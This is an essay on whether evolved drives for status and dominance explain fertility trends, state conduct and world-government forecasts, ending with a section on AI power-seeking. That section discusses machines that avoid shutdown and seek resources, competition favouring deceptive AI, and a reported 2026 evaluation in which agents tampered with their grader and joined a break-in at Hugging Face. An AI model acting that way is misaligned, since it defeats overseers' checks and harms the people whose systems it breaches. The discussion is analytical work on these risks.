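In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining called the relation between social and reproductive success the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. Sociobiologists had argued that people strive for wealth and rank because these bring more children, but Vining pointed out that in modern populations people with more wealth and rank tended to have fewer children. Bostrom cites a twin study in which university-educated women had 35 percent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports an effect in the same direction among Chilean women past childbearing age.

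Later work showed that the relation differs between the sexes. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found in 2008 that British men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless. Among British women, higher income went with fewer children. Across eight societies, the reproductive advantage of wealthier men was smallest in the industrial ones. Vining was right that modern life had weakened the link, but it had not disappeared everywhere for men. The pattern among women may be changing, since Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among the poorer and less educated.

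Symons's answer to Vining does not depend on any of these figures. If people are adaptation executors, a drive for status can persist even when status brings no extra children. A 1993 study of Canadian men by Daniel Pérusse supports this. Men of higher status did not have more children, but Pérusse estimated from their sexual histories that they would have had more if nobody used contraception.

In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a direct test of the idea that having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations. They studied about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and followed their descendants over four generations. People who had few children had more successful descendants, as measured by education, income and similar outcomes, and this benefit was greatest for families who were already well off. But they ended up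 with fewer descendants, since the number of children a person had strongly predicted the number of later descendants.

This is good evidence against the view that modern parents are maximising fitness in the long run. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) also cites a study of men in New Mexico in which the number of grandchildren rose almost linearly with the number of children. The Swedish families did live through a century of unusual peace and welfare provision, and if wealth mainly saves a lineage during rare famines or wars, four generations there would be too few to show the benefit. But that would make the claim about fitness very hard to check, and a forecaster would still have no reason to think that today's parents are planning for such events.

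### Replies from the success of the species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues against Soares that humans have succeeded at reproduction, since there are now more than eight billion of them. He estimates that they have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, and says that with an overall result this good, it doesn't matter whether individuals think about fitness. He adds that some people do think about it, and that their genes would have spread if the other drives had failed more often.

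Critics in the comments replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations as such. If a gene's carriers have slightly more young than other members of the species, the gene will spread to the whole species, even if every copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction and the species dwindles as a result. A gene with the opposite effects will vanish, even though it would have increased everyone's reproduction. This holds most clearly when the environment can support only a fixed number of animals. While a species is expanding, relative and absolute success are harder to tell apart.

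Cannell answers that by this standard a gene would count as a complete success if it reached every member of a population by cutting that population from a million to ten. This is a fair objection to the word "success", but it does not help a forecaster who wants to know what people are trying to do. For example, one commenter suggested measuring success by total body mass. Cattle have done better than humans by that measure because humans breed them for food, but this does not show what a cow wants. Similarly, much of the recent growth in human numbers came from falling death rates, while births per woman fell. People who wanted their children to live, and learned how to keep them alive, could produce that growth without wanting as many descendants as possible.

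Some of the other replies to Soares change the meaning of fitness. One commenter argued that humans pass on ideas as well as genes, so any measure that leaves out ideas is meaningless. By that standard, a childless teacher with thousands of students might count as very fit. This may be a useful way to study culture, but it gives up the prediction about children that made the original claim interesting. If any lasting influence counts as fitness, almost every ambitious person would seem to be maximising it.

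Shoshannah Tekofsky's reply is better. She says she knows people who make all their major decisions with their children in mind, and that the rest of us look like poor maximisers because the environment changed too fast. Like Bostrom, she expects selection to favour a direct wish for children if conditions stay stable, and she thinks a few generations would be enough. Another commenter accepted the forecast but pointed out that such people are still a small minority, so it fits our descendants better than us.

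### How long the mismatch could last

Collins and Page built selection on fertility into the United Nations' method of projecting population. The UN model they started from assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-run average. They replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, which biologists use to calculate how fast a trait changes under selection:

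change in f over five years = (h² / g) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family a child comes from. The two differ because large families contribute more children. If half of women have no children and half have four, the average woman has two, but every child comes from a family with four children. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in family size due to genetic differences, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation. Collins and Page set h² at 0.3, the middle of a range of estimates from 0.2 to 0.4, and g at 6.

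They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of events, under which θ is always one more than f. The model's central result is therefore that fertility rises by 0.3/6 × 1 = 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 per generation, whatever level it starts from. Over the 17 steps from 2010–15 to the end of the century, this adds 0.85 children, taking Europe from about 1.6 to near 2.46 in their projection.

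| Median projection for about 2100 | UN-style model | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility rate | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility rate | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

There is decent evidence that fertility is heritable. Among Danish twins, genetic differences explained almost none of the variation in women's fertility before birth rates began to fall, but as much as 40 to 50 percent during the fall. That makes sense if selection had already removed most of the genetic variation that affected fertility under the old conditions, and contraception and careers then made other genetic differences matter. In a later Danish sample, the 8.8 percent of people with four or more siblings accounted for 15.1 percent of their generation's births.

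The other assumptions are more doubtful. Where most couples stop at two children, family sizes vary less than the Poisson formula implies, so selection is slower. Collins and Page acknowledge that the model also leaves out new cultural or technological changes that might lower fertility. In the model, selection adds 0.1 to a country's fertility rate over ten years, but Singapore's rate recently fell by 0.37 in ten years. Selection may still have been raising fertility in Singapore, but something else lowered it by several times as much.

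Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, dispute the conclusion that a high-fertility group must eventually make the population grow. In one of their examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four in five daughters of high-fertility mothers are also high-fertility, as are a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility mothers. High-fertility women therefore have only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 high-fertility daughters each, and too few daughters of low-fertility mothers switch to make up the difference. The population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation. But the result is sensitive to the inheritance rate. If 82 percent of daughters took after their high-fertility mothers instead of 80, the population would grow.

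The example matters more because high-fertility groups have not kept their fertility high. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility fell in all but two of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. In India they divided women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and fertility fell in every group. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility in both groups fell by about 20 percent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. Bostrom had suggested that culture might close the gap faster than genes, citing the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose women had nine children on average. A sect can close the gap for the wider population only if most of its children stay and keep having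 large families.

In recent forecasts, low fertility persists. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where women's lifetime births have fallen low, they have not recovered in later cohorts. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) forecasts that all 44 populations with fewer than 1.5 births per woman in 2023 will still be below that level in 2038. The United Nations now projects 10.2 billion people in 2100, well below Collins and Page's 12.4 billion, and Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak around 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

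Selection may still be narrowing the mismatch, because types with more children can make up a growing share of a population even as it shrinks. Arenberg and colleagues' argument about total numbers doesn't rule this out. But even on Collins and Page's favourable assumptions, a country at 1.5 births per woman needs two generations to get back to 2.1, which is too slow to affect a struggle for control that ends within a few decades.

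The forecast also depends on which traits are spreading. Collins and Page treat fertility as a composite of many traits, including the wish for children, conscientiousness, the ability to attract a mate and physiology, and do not say which of them selection favours. Selection could raise fertility by favouring carelessness with contraception as well as by favouring the wish for children. So even if fertility recovers completely, a forecaster interested in competition cannot assume that the drive for status will again lead to more children.

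### The dream time

In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 blog post, Hanson argued that this mismatch belongs to a brief, exceptional era. For most of the past, people lived near subsistence, and serious mistakes meant fewer surviving children. Since the industrial revolution, wealth has grown faster than population, so people can keep beliefs and habits that do nothing for their survival or reproduction. Hanson expects selection to catch up eventually. Our distant descendants would then live near subsistence again, with behaviour well fitted to their world, and would look back on our time as a dream.

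Malthus predicted that population growth would keep workers poor, but incomes rose. Bostrom thinks this is because people want few children and humans reproduce slowly. If either of these changed, he thinks population could again outgrow the economy.

The fertility figures support the thesis that much present behaviour is maladaptive, but they are much weaker evidence of when the dream time will end. A world population that peaks this century would delay the return to subsistence. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson challenged people who are confident that selection will soon end the fall in population, and one of the two researchers behind the heritability model replied that his question was fair. The end of the dream time also depends on competition continuing. Hanson thought that a few choices about global coordination, made in our deluded era, might decide the course of history.

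If he is right about the present, those choices will fall to people whose motives no longer serve their fitness.

### Predicting from drives

The drive for status remains strong in modern conditions. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points to people who spend decades pursuing prestige within their profession, in careers that did not exist among foragers. The marks of status vary from money to scientific citations to military success, and people learn to recognise and pursue whichever ones count around them. By contrast, the paper argues, a man who finds a woman attractive because of signs of youth and health will usually still do so after he learns that she is infertile.

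Some readers objected that we may be giving the name "status" to whatever people turned out to want. Another objection was that most people have a loose collection of motives related to status and no single goal. Both objections limit what a forecaster can predict. Someone who wants respect may find it in politics, but also in an obscure hobby or on an internet forum, where success threatens nobody. So even if we know that ambition persists, we can't infer how many people will direct it at power over others.

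A forecaster should therefore say whether a prediction depends on a drive or on fitness. One test is to suppose that the predicted action would bring no extra descendants and see whether the prediction still follows. For example, a drive for status would still lead us to predict that a head of government will try to hold on to power, even if the leader has no children and can no longer have any. But if the prediction depends on the claim that power spreads the leader's genes, it no longer follows, and the forecaster needs evidence that power still has that effect. A prediction about which traits will be common in five hundred years does depend on the number of descendants, so the strength of people's ambition today is relevant only if ambitious people leave more descendants.

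## Moving from individual drives to the behaviour of groups and states

Even a dictator would need soldiers, officials and taxpayers to take control of the world, so a forecaster who has shown that people want status, or will fight when they stand to gain, must still explain how those motives affect what large groups do. Four attempts at this reach different results: lasting rivalry between groups, states that seek dominance, a world state that gives everyone recognition, and a single ruling class that spans the world.

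### Cooperation for the sake of rivalry

The biologist Richard Alexander suggested in 1967 that humans had become their own main hostile force of nature. Most species contend chiefly with predators, parasites, disease, hunger and weather. Alexander argues in *Darwin's challenges and the future of human society* that our ancestors became so good at handling these threats that other groups of humans were the greatest remaining danger. A larger and more united group could beat a smaller one, so selection favoured whatever held large groups together. The first such bond was kinship. Because human fathers can usually identify their children, people can trace relatives through both parents, which connects far more of a band than the mother's line alone. Larger groups also needed leaders, and moral rules that made members willing to make sacrifices for one another.

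On this view, kindness within the group and hostility toward outsiders evolved together, because kindness helped groups win. Alexander quotes the writer Robert Bigelow, who gave the hydrogen bomb as an example of our talent for friendly cooperation, since only a network of devoted teams could build one.

Extending the argument from individuals to groups takes little extra reasoning here, because the motives already concern groups. The loyalty that people once felt toward a band can attach to a nation or an alliance. But a final merger into one group containing everybody would differ from all the earlier ones, since that group would have no rival to unite against. Alexander finds no evidence that humans have ever behaved as a single cooperating population. Even the Olympic Games are a contest between nations. A related difficulty is that solving global problems such as climate change requires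 sacrifices from everyone, and people notice when they give up more than others.

This argument counts against a world united by consent, but it gives much less reason to doubt that one group could conquer the rest, since its main mechanism is that strong groups beat weak ones. The difficulty would come after the conquest. Hanson similarly predicts in *World Government* that a world government would attract less loyalty and more complaints than nations do, because outside threats often make people within a nation feel united. He adds that it would have no outside enemy to bring it down, so it might last even if it did harm.

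Alexander thinks people might overcome the problem if they understood their own evolved biases, and calls this difficult but "surely not impossible". His account would be weaker if an alliance grew steadily closer while its enemies grew weaker, or if evidence showed that ancestral groups seldom fought.

### Dominance and fear

The frequency of ancestral war also matters to Johnson and Thayer's argument in *The evolution of offensive realism* (2016). Offensive realism, a theory of international politics associated with John Mearsheimer, holds that each state does best to gain as much power as it can, with dominance over the whole system as the ultimate goal, because no world government protects states and no state can be sure what the others intend. Mearsheimer attributes this conduct to anarchy, the absence of a higher authority, whereas Johnson and Thayer attribute it to human nature. They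 argue that our ancestors lived under anarchy for millions of years, and that this gave us three dispositions that match Mearsheimer's account of states: egoism, a desire for dominance, and a bias toward our own group that makes us fear others.

Johnson and Thayer open with chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda. Over ten years, males from a large community crept into their neighbours' territory about twice a month and beat to death any male they found alone. After 18 such killings, the neighbouring group had almost ceased to exist, and the Ngogo chimpanzees had enlarged their territory by more than 20 percent. Johnson and Thayer think similar conditions led both chimpanzees and humans to evolve a tendency to attack when the odds are overwhelmingly in their favour and otherwise keep away. They do not claim that humans inherited this behaviour from a common ancestor.

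If human drives cause the conduct that offensive realism describes, that conduct should appear wherever external restraints are weak, including in civil wars, party politics and lightly regulated markets. Leaders should also enjoy power, whereas in Mearsheimer's theory they might pursue it reluctantly, for the sake of safety.

### How common ancestral war was

Estimates of ancestral violence differ partly because they cover different kinds of death and different populations. Johnson and Thayer put war at about 15 percent of male deaths in small-scale societies, compared with about 1 percent in the United States and Europe in the twentieth century. Alexander's figure of 20 to 30 percent of men covers every kind of killing by other humans. The economist Samuel Bowles counted both sexes, but only among foragers. For *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human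 Social Behaviors?* (2009), he compiled evidence from 15 archaeological sites and from ethnographic studies of eight foraging peoples. War caused an average of about 14 percent of adult deaths in both the archaeological and the ethnographic evidence. Among the eight peoples, the share ranged from 4 percent for the Anbara of northern Australia to 30 percent for the Ache of Paraguay.

Bowles wanted to know whether so much killing could have made people more altruistic. If a gene for taking risks on the group's behalf left its bearers with 3 percent fewer offspring, selection within groups would reduce it from 90 percent of the population to 10 percent in about 150 generations. But the gene can survive if groups with more altruists win more wars and take over the losers' land. Bowles calculated that war at the rates he found, between groups that differed genetically about as much as recent foragers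 do, could offset a loss of this size. This would support Alexander's view that friendliness within groups and war between them evolved together. Johnson and Thayer doubt that selection between groups had much effect on human genes, but they point out that even if it did, it would not make the world more peaceful, because it favours altruism only toward one's own group.

The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg reached a very different conclusion in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013). They examined 21 mobile forager societies and left out settled and horse-riding peoples, whose ways of life are comparatively recent. Ethnographers had recorded 148 lethal events in these societies. Lone killers were responsible for more than half. Almost two thirds were accidents, executions within the group, or the result of family disputes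 and personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. The Tiwi of northern Australia accounted for 69 of the 148. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most killings among mobile foragers were homicides and only a minority were acts of war. Fry has also objected that ranchers and settlers, not other foragers, carried out many of the killings behind the high figures for the Ache.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Fry and Söderberg counted events, so a massacre and a single murder each count once, and their figures do not show what share of people died in war. Many of the ethnographers also arrived after governments had begun to suppress fighting. Bowles's sites may instead overrepresent violence, since archaeologists are more likely to write about a cemetery if the skeletons have arrowheads in them. War was probably common in some places and rare in others. That is a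 problem for Alexander's argument, which requires war to have been the main force of selection on our species. Johnson and Thayer's argument requires less war, since even occasional raids could favour wariness of strangers.

For a forecast about great powers, how foragers fight may matter more than how often they fight. Johnson and Thayer cite research by Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki, who found that foragers kill by raid and ambush when they have a large advantage and avoid battles between equal sides. Selection under those conditions gives little guidance on how leaders will act when a rival state can strike back.

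### From leaders to states

Johnson and Thayer give four reasons why personal drives should influence a state's conduct. Citizens' preferences affect who holds office. People design and staff the bureaucracies. Leaders make the main strategic choices and take advice from other people. Group discussion may also amplify the drives, especially among men. Leaders are also unlikely to be typical, because ambitious people seek office, hesitant candidates tend to lose, and self-interested people are more likely to reach the top. Once in power, leaders tend to listen to hawkish advisers, and holding power makes them want more of it.

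The argument about leaders is the best of these, because it would hold even if most people had little interest in dominating anyone. But a leader who craves rank already has it, and could lose it by losing a war. Whether ambition leads to foreign expansion depends on what keeps the leader in office, which varies between states.

In an earlier version of the theory, *Bringing in Darwin* (2000), Thayer argued that evolution could give realism the scientific standing it lacked. Duncan Bell and Paul MacDonald disputed this in *Start the Evolution without Us* (2001), an exchange of letters with Thayer. According to the blog post *Biology of conflict*, which quotes them, they denied that evolutionary theory offers a widely accepted explanation of human behaviour. Biologists disagree about which motives selection produced and how far those motives govern modern conduct, and Thayer had relied on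 sociobiology, which was one side in that dispute. *'Human nature', science and international political theory* argues that scholars should resist both premature generalisations from evolutionary psychology and blanket rejections of it.

An older objection to any theory of this kind is that a constant cause cannot by itself explain a change. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz observed in 1959 that if human nature caused war in 1914, it must also have caused peace in 1910.

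Johnson and Thayer reply that evolved drives are conditional. Threat and anarchy arouse them, while security subdues them, as it has in western Europe under American protection. This is a good answer to the charge that they treat people as permanently aggressive, and it agrees with the Hawk-Dove game, but it makes the theory harder to test. Johnson and Thayer expect the same conduct from states as Mearsheimer does, so evidence that states seek power cannot show whose explanation is right. When states cooperate, Johnson and Thayer say either that the alliance serves its members' power or that costly institutions are holding the drives back. Their one distinctive prediction is that states with more women in power should be less domineering, but they weaken it by adding that women who reach the top may resemble the men who do. The clearest evidence against their theory would be a great power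 that, over a long period, repeatedly chose not to expand when it could have done so at little risk.

Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, explains expansionist great powers without appealing to evolved motives. He borrows the economist Stephen Enke's example of flies on a cold night, in which the flies inside a warm house are no cleverer than those dying outside. Similarly, the most powerful states may owe their position to habits that happened to suit the international order. Modern states can survive easily, as Norway, Niger and North Korea show, but staying a great power is hard. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands stopped competing and survived, so the remaining competitors were states whose institutions and beliefs led them to expand. Other states copied the successful ones, as Germany copied the nationalism of Napoleonic France. In democracies,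 elections discourage expansion, because voters care about security and tend to reward politicians who provide it.

Swedes presumably have much the same inherited drives as they had in the seventeenth century, when their country was a great power, so Rendall's account explains the change in Sweden's conduct more easily than a general desire for dominance does. If every great power became a stable democracy, Rendall would expect less expansion, whereas Johnson and Thayer would expect the drives to return once the stakes were high enough. Neither theory implies that an expansionist state will succeed, and Rendall notes that coalitions have repeatedly defeated states that tried to dominate the others.

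### Recognition and the world state

People might also unite the world because they want respect. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) starts from the struggle for recognition, in which individuals and groups want others to accept them as agents whose will counts. He takes this idea from Hegel's philosophy, not from biology, so anyone who uses it in an evolutionary forecast has to add the claim that natural selection gave us this desire.

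Groups that are denied recognition will fight for it, and wars become more destructive as weapons improve. In Wendt's theory, these two pressures move the world through five stages. In the first, a system of states, no state's right to exist is secure. In the second, governments accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. In the third, they settle their disputes peacefully but have no duty to defend each other. The fourth stage, collective security, adds that duty. In the fifth, states give up the right to return to war, and a common authority can enforce the recognition that each has won. The result is a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, which Wendt guesses will take one or two centuries to emerge. He does not think it needs a single army or a world president. Even without them, it would count as a singleton if it could reliably enforce its decisions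 against any member.

Wendt extends his argument from persons to states by treating the two alike, so that a state can also suffer humiliation and struggle against it. The comparison has some basis, since citizens who identify with their country feel slights against it as their own. But governments often tolerate an insult when trade or safety is at stake, and citizens of one country can disagree about whether there was an insult.

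A more serious problem is that the theory works only if people are content with equality. Wendt argues that an empire could not be the final stage, because its subjects would keep struggling. This resembles Boehm's finding that foragers combine against anyone who tries to become their master. However, the evidence on status in nonindustrial societies concerns rank, and ranking high means standing above others. If selection led people to want high rank, the strongest states would be dissatisfied in a world of equals, and they are also the states best able to prevent one. Destructive weapons might not lead states to unite either, since two nuclear powers that dare not fight could remain separate.

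The political scientist Vaughn Shannon raised a different objection in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005). Wendt had become known for arguing that the effects of anarchy depend on how states choose to treat one another. Shannon argued that Wendt's new theory neglects human agency while also relying on it. People have to grant recognition and build institutions, and if they do so freely, they could also choose not to. He also thought that calling a world state inevitable distracted from asking which conditions would make one possible.

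Wendt answers that choices affect when and how the world state arrives, but not whether it does. This is consistent, since a random path can have a predictable end. A drunk staggering at random between a wall and a gutter will eventually end up in the gutter, though nobody can predict his path. But the argument requires the world state to be like the gutter, a condition that the world can enter but not leave, and many unions in history have broken up. The argument also allows any setback to count as a delay. However, a world order that openly ranked its peoples and lasted for many generations without growing resistance would be strong evidence against the theory.

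### Gossip and a world elite

In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson argues that prestigious people around the world now reach consensus much as forager bands did. In a band, he says, people gossiped about a problem until they agreed on what to do, and everyone then went along because anyone who held out would lose status. Regulators everywhere now adopt the elite consensus, since a regulator who does something different will get far more of the blame if their policy fails. Hanson's forecast largely leaves out rivalry between governments.

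Hanson's evidence is that national policies differ surprisingly little. Most countries copied American approaches to radio spectrum and aviation, which he thinks were bad. Many people predicted that China would defy the rest of the world on human cloning, and it did not. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, public health authorities planned to treat the virus much like earlier ones. Then elites changed their minds, and most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, he describes this elite culture as a close substitute for a world government.

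In *The Coming World Ruling Class*, Hanson proposes that communities pass through a standard sequence, from many competing groups to two sides and then to a single ruling class whose members know one another and agree on who belongs. Families, firms and small towns usually have one dominant coalition, while large democracies usually divide into two camps. He expects the world to follow the same sequence as it becomes more connected and its people more alike. Near the end, the main political dispute would be whether to let this class take over, and one side would keep nominating candidates whom the leaders of the media, universities and law call "not serious". He accepts that the process may take centuries.

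The motive in this forecast is the wish to keep one's standing among one's peers, and there is plenty of evidence that people have it. The step from person to group is also easier than in the other forecasts, because the elite is a set of people who talk to each other. It is harder to show that their talk explains the policies. Hanson accepts that regulators may copy whichever country first needed rules for a technology. A reader of his post suggested that regulators also react in the same way to the same accidents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need cases in which officials had the same evidence but moved in different social circles.

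The consensus also seems too weak to count as a singleton. In the spring of 2020, Sweden kept its primary schools open and imposed no general lockdown, and foreign critics had little power to change this. Disapproval would not stop a large state with an army, though it may restrain a health ministry.

Hanson has since tried a rough test of his claim that modern culture is returning to forager ways. For *Staying Like Foragers*, he asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and sort them by whether they moved toward the style of foragers or farmers. Of the changes the models could classify, 37 percent moved toward foragers between 1400 and 1726. The share rose to 59 percent in the next century, 65 percent in the following one, and 89 percent in the century to 2026. This is weak evidence, because the models both chose and sorted the changes,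 and their training text may have included Hanson's theory. Even if the trend is real, it need not lead to a ruling class. The foragers Boehm described used gossip to bring down men who tried to rule them, so people who return to forager habits might do the same to a world elite.

Hanson does not expect a formal world government soon. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that existing forms of government seem to become less competent at larger scales, and that a world government built on them would face strong resistance and probably would not last. His forecast of an informal merger is easier to check, because the merger would not be happening if elites in the major powers stayed in close contact for decades while their countries' policies on important technologies diverged.

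### The American nuclear monopoly

From the end of the Second World War until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to impose a world order. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that surpass human intelligence, Bostrom describes two ways it might have tried. It could have built a large arsenal and destroyed, or threatened to destroy, any rival nuclear programme. Or it could have used its bombs as leverage to negotiate a strong international government.

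Both ideas had supporters at the time. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. The American government tried negotiation. Its Baruch Plan of June 1946 would have placed all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

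Bostrom gives five reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. People tend to value further gains less as they get more, so someone who has enough may refuse to risk it for ten times as much. Organisations often follow rules and customs without calculating what would gain them the most. They may be confused or uncertain about their position. A takeover also has drawbacks. Finally, the people who carry it out have to trust one another. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 in which 60 could seize power and exclude the other 40. Of those 60, 35 could then exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the last 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep the existing rules, even if they would be among the first winners.

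The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, largely because of the harm an attack would have caused and the risk that it would fail. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself bring about surrender. Soviet troops might meanwhile have overrun western Europe. Uncertainty about how soon the monopoly would end also mattered. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

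It is harder to say what American leaders would have done if victory had been easy. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, argued against a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it might not make Moscow give in. Both reasons favoured restraint, so we cannot tell from the decision which would have prevailed if they had conflicted. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 120, and the United States still had not attacked, so its small early arsenal cannot fully explain its restraint. By then, though, the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, at least against America's allies.

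The episode refutes the simple claim that a state will turn any large lead into domination. It is only weak evidence against Johnson and Thayer, who expect attacks when the risk is low. The Ngogo chimpanzees killed isolated males who had no chance against a group, and American planners never had so safe a target. For the episode to test their theory properly, Johnson and Thayer would have to say beforehand how safe an attack must be for evolved drives to lead to it. The failure of the Baruch Plan doesn't show which theory is right either. Alexander would expect two rival coalitions to have trouble merging, and Johnson and Thayer would expect each to fear the other. Wendt could argue that the plan failed to recognise the Soviet Union as an equal, because it asked the Soviets to accept inspections while the United States kept its bombs.

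People who cite these years as a reason to expect restraint from a future leading power should therefore say which of Bostrom's reasons they rely on. Better weapons could make an attack easier, and better intelligence could show the leader exactly how far behind its rivals were. The only remaining restraints would then be limited appetites, respect for rules and the conspirators' distrust of one another.

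## Deciding whether artificial agents would share these drives

A machine in control of an army might have none of the restraints that can hold back a human leader, but it might also have no wish to dominate anyone.

The psychologist Steven Pinker sees no reason why an artificial agent should have a drive for power. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he argues that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with "a Nietzschean will to power". Intelligence, in his account, is the ability to find means to an end, and does not determine what that end is. Humans have both intelligence and ambition because both came from natural selection, which is a competitive process. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued similarly in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*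 (2019) that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others.

For example, programmers have spent decades making chess programs stronger. The programs now beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than before.

This is a sound objection to the view that machines will be ambitious just because they are clever. But a machine could acquire the drive without inheriting it from ancestors. It might seek power as a means to some other goal, firms and states might select for power-seeking systems, or the machine might learn human motives from human writing. Any one of these could happen without the others.

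### Power as a means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems will have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless someone explicitly builds them not to. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed several such means: survival, keeping one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

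A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems will prove no more of them if someone switches it off, and will stop trying if someone gives it a different goal. With more computers, it could prove theorems faster. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, to protect its goal and to acquire computers, although it feels neither fear nor ambition. This reasoning applies even though the machine never evolved.

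The instrumental convergence argument applies only to an agent that cares about results some way into the future and understands that people can switch it off or change it. A chess program meets neither condition. Seeking power must also be worthwhile for the agent. A factory needs electricity, but its owners usually buy it instead of seizing the power station. If an agent can get more of what it wants by trading or obeying, the same argument implies that it has a reason to do so.

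The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects, in *What Does AI Want?*, that people use the word "goal" for two things. Evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, whereas a program has a narrow target and no notion of itself. He says a language model does nothing until someone asks it something. This describes a chatbot well, but it is less reassuring about agents that work on a task for hours or days. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Having a task seems to have been enough to make them seek unauthorized access. This behavior isn't evidence of a lasting wish for power, which instrumental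 convergence doesn't require.

Unlike an ambitious person, a power-seeking agent of this kind would not care about rank for its own sake, so it might be content with a low position that served its goal. Copies of the agent that all wanted the same result would have little to fight over, so they would lack the distrust that divides Bostrom's hundred conspirators.

### Selection by firms and states

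Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, disputes the premise that machines do not evolve. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI development will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in reproductive success.

The condition of variation seems easy to meet, since there are many different AI systems. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks does not say where new variation will come from. Computers copy almost perfectly, so most differences between AI systems come from designers' deliberate changes. These changes can be large, and designers have some idea of their effects.

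Retention is also plausible, because developers reuse designs and training methods that worked. But they also borrow from rivals, so a useful feature can spread even if the system that first had it doesn't leave more successors. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens the comparison with natural selection. The comparison still has some force, since bacteria also swap genes and still evolve.

Differential success holds too, because firms and users adopt some systems and abandon others. Hendrycks argues that competition will make companies and governments choose the most effective agents, and that these will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. He also argues that competition will lead people to hand more decisions to AI. A firm that lets its AI act alone may outpace one that checks every step, so firms may give up caution even if all of them would prefer to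 keep it. He doubts that the usual sources of altruism would protect us. Humans and AI systems are not kin, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect them to make sacrifices for us, and we may have little to offer in exchange for help from systems that surpass us at everything.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. In their account, domestication differs from blind selection in who controls reproduction. At present people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. If developers and customers want obedient systems, competition between developers could make AI more docile.

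Whether a breeder is choosing the traits matters a great deal for forecasting which ones will spread. Hendrycks considers the difference between natural and artificial selection to have little theoretical importance, and he is right when the question is whether evolution occurs.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Even perfectly docile systems would be only partly reassuring about the prospect of a singleton, because human rulers who used them as soldiers and officials would face less resistance when acting on their own evolved drives.

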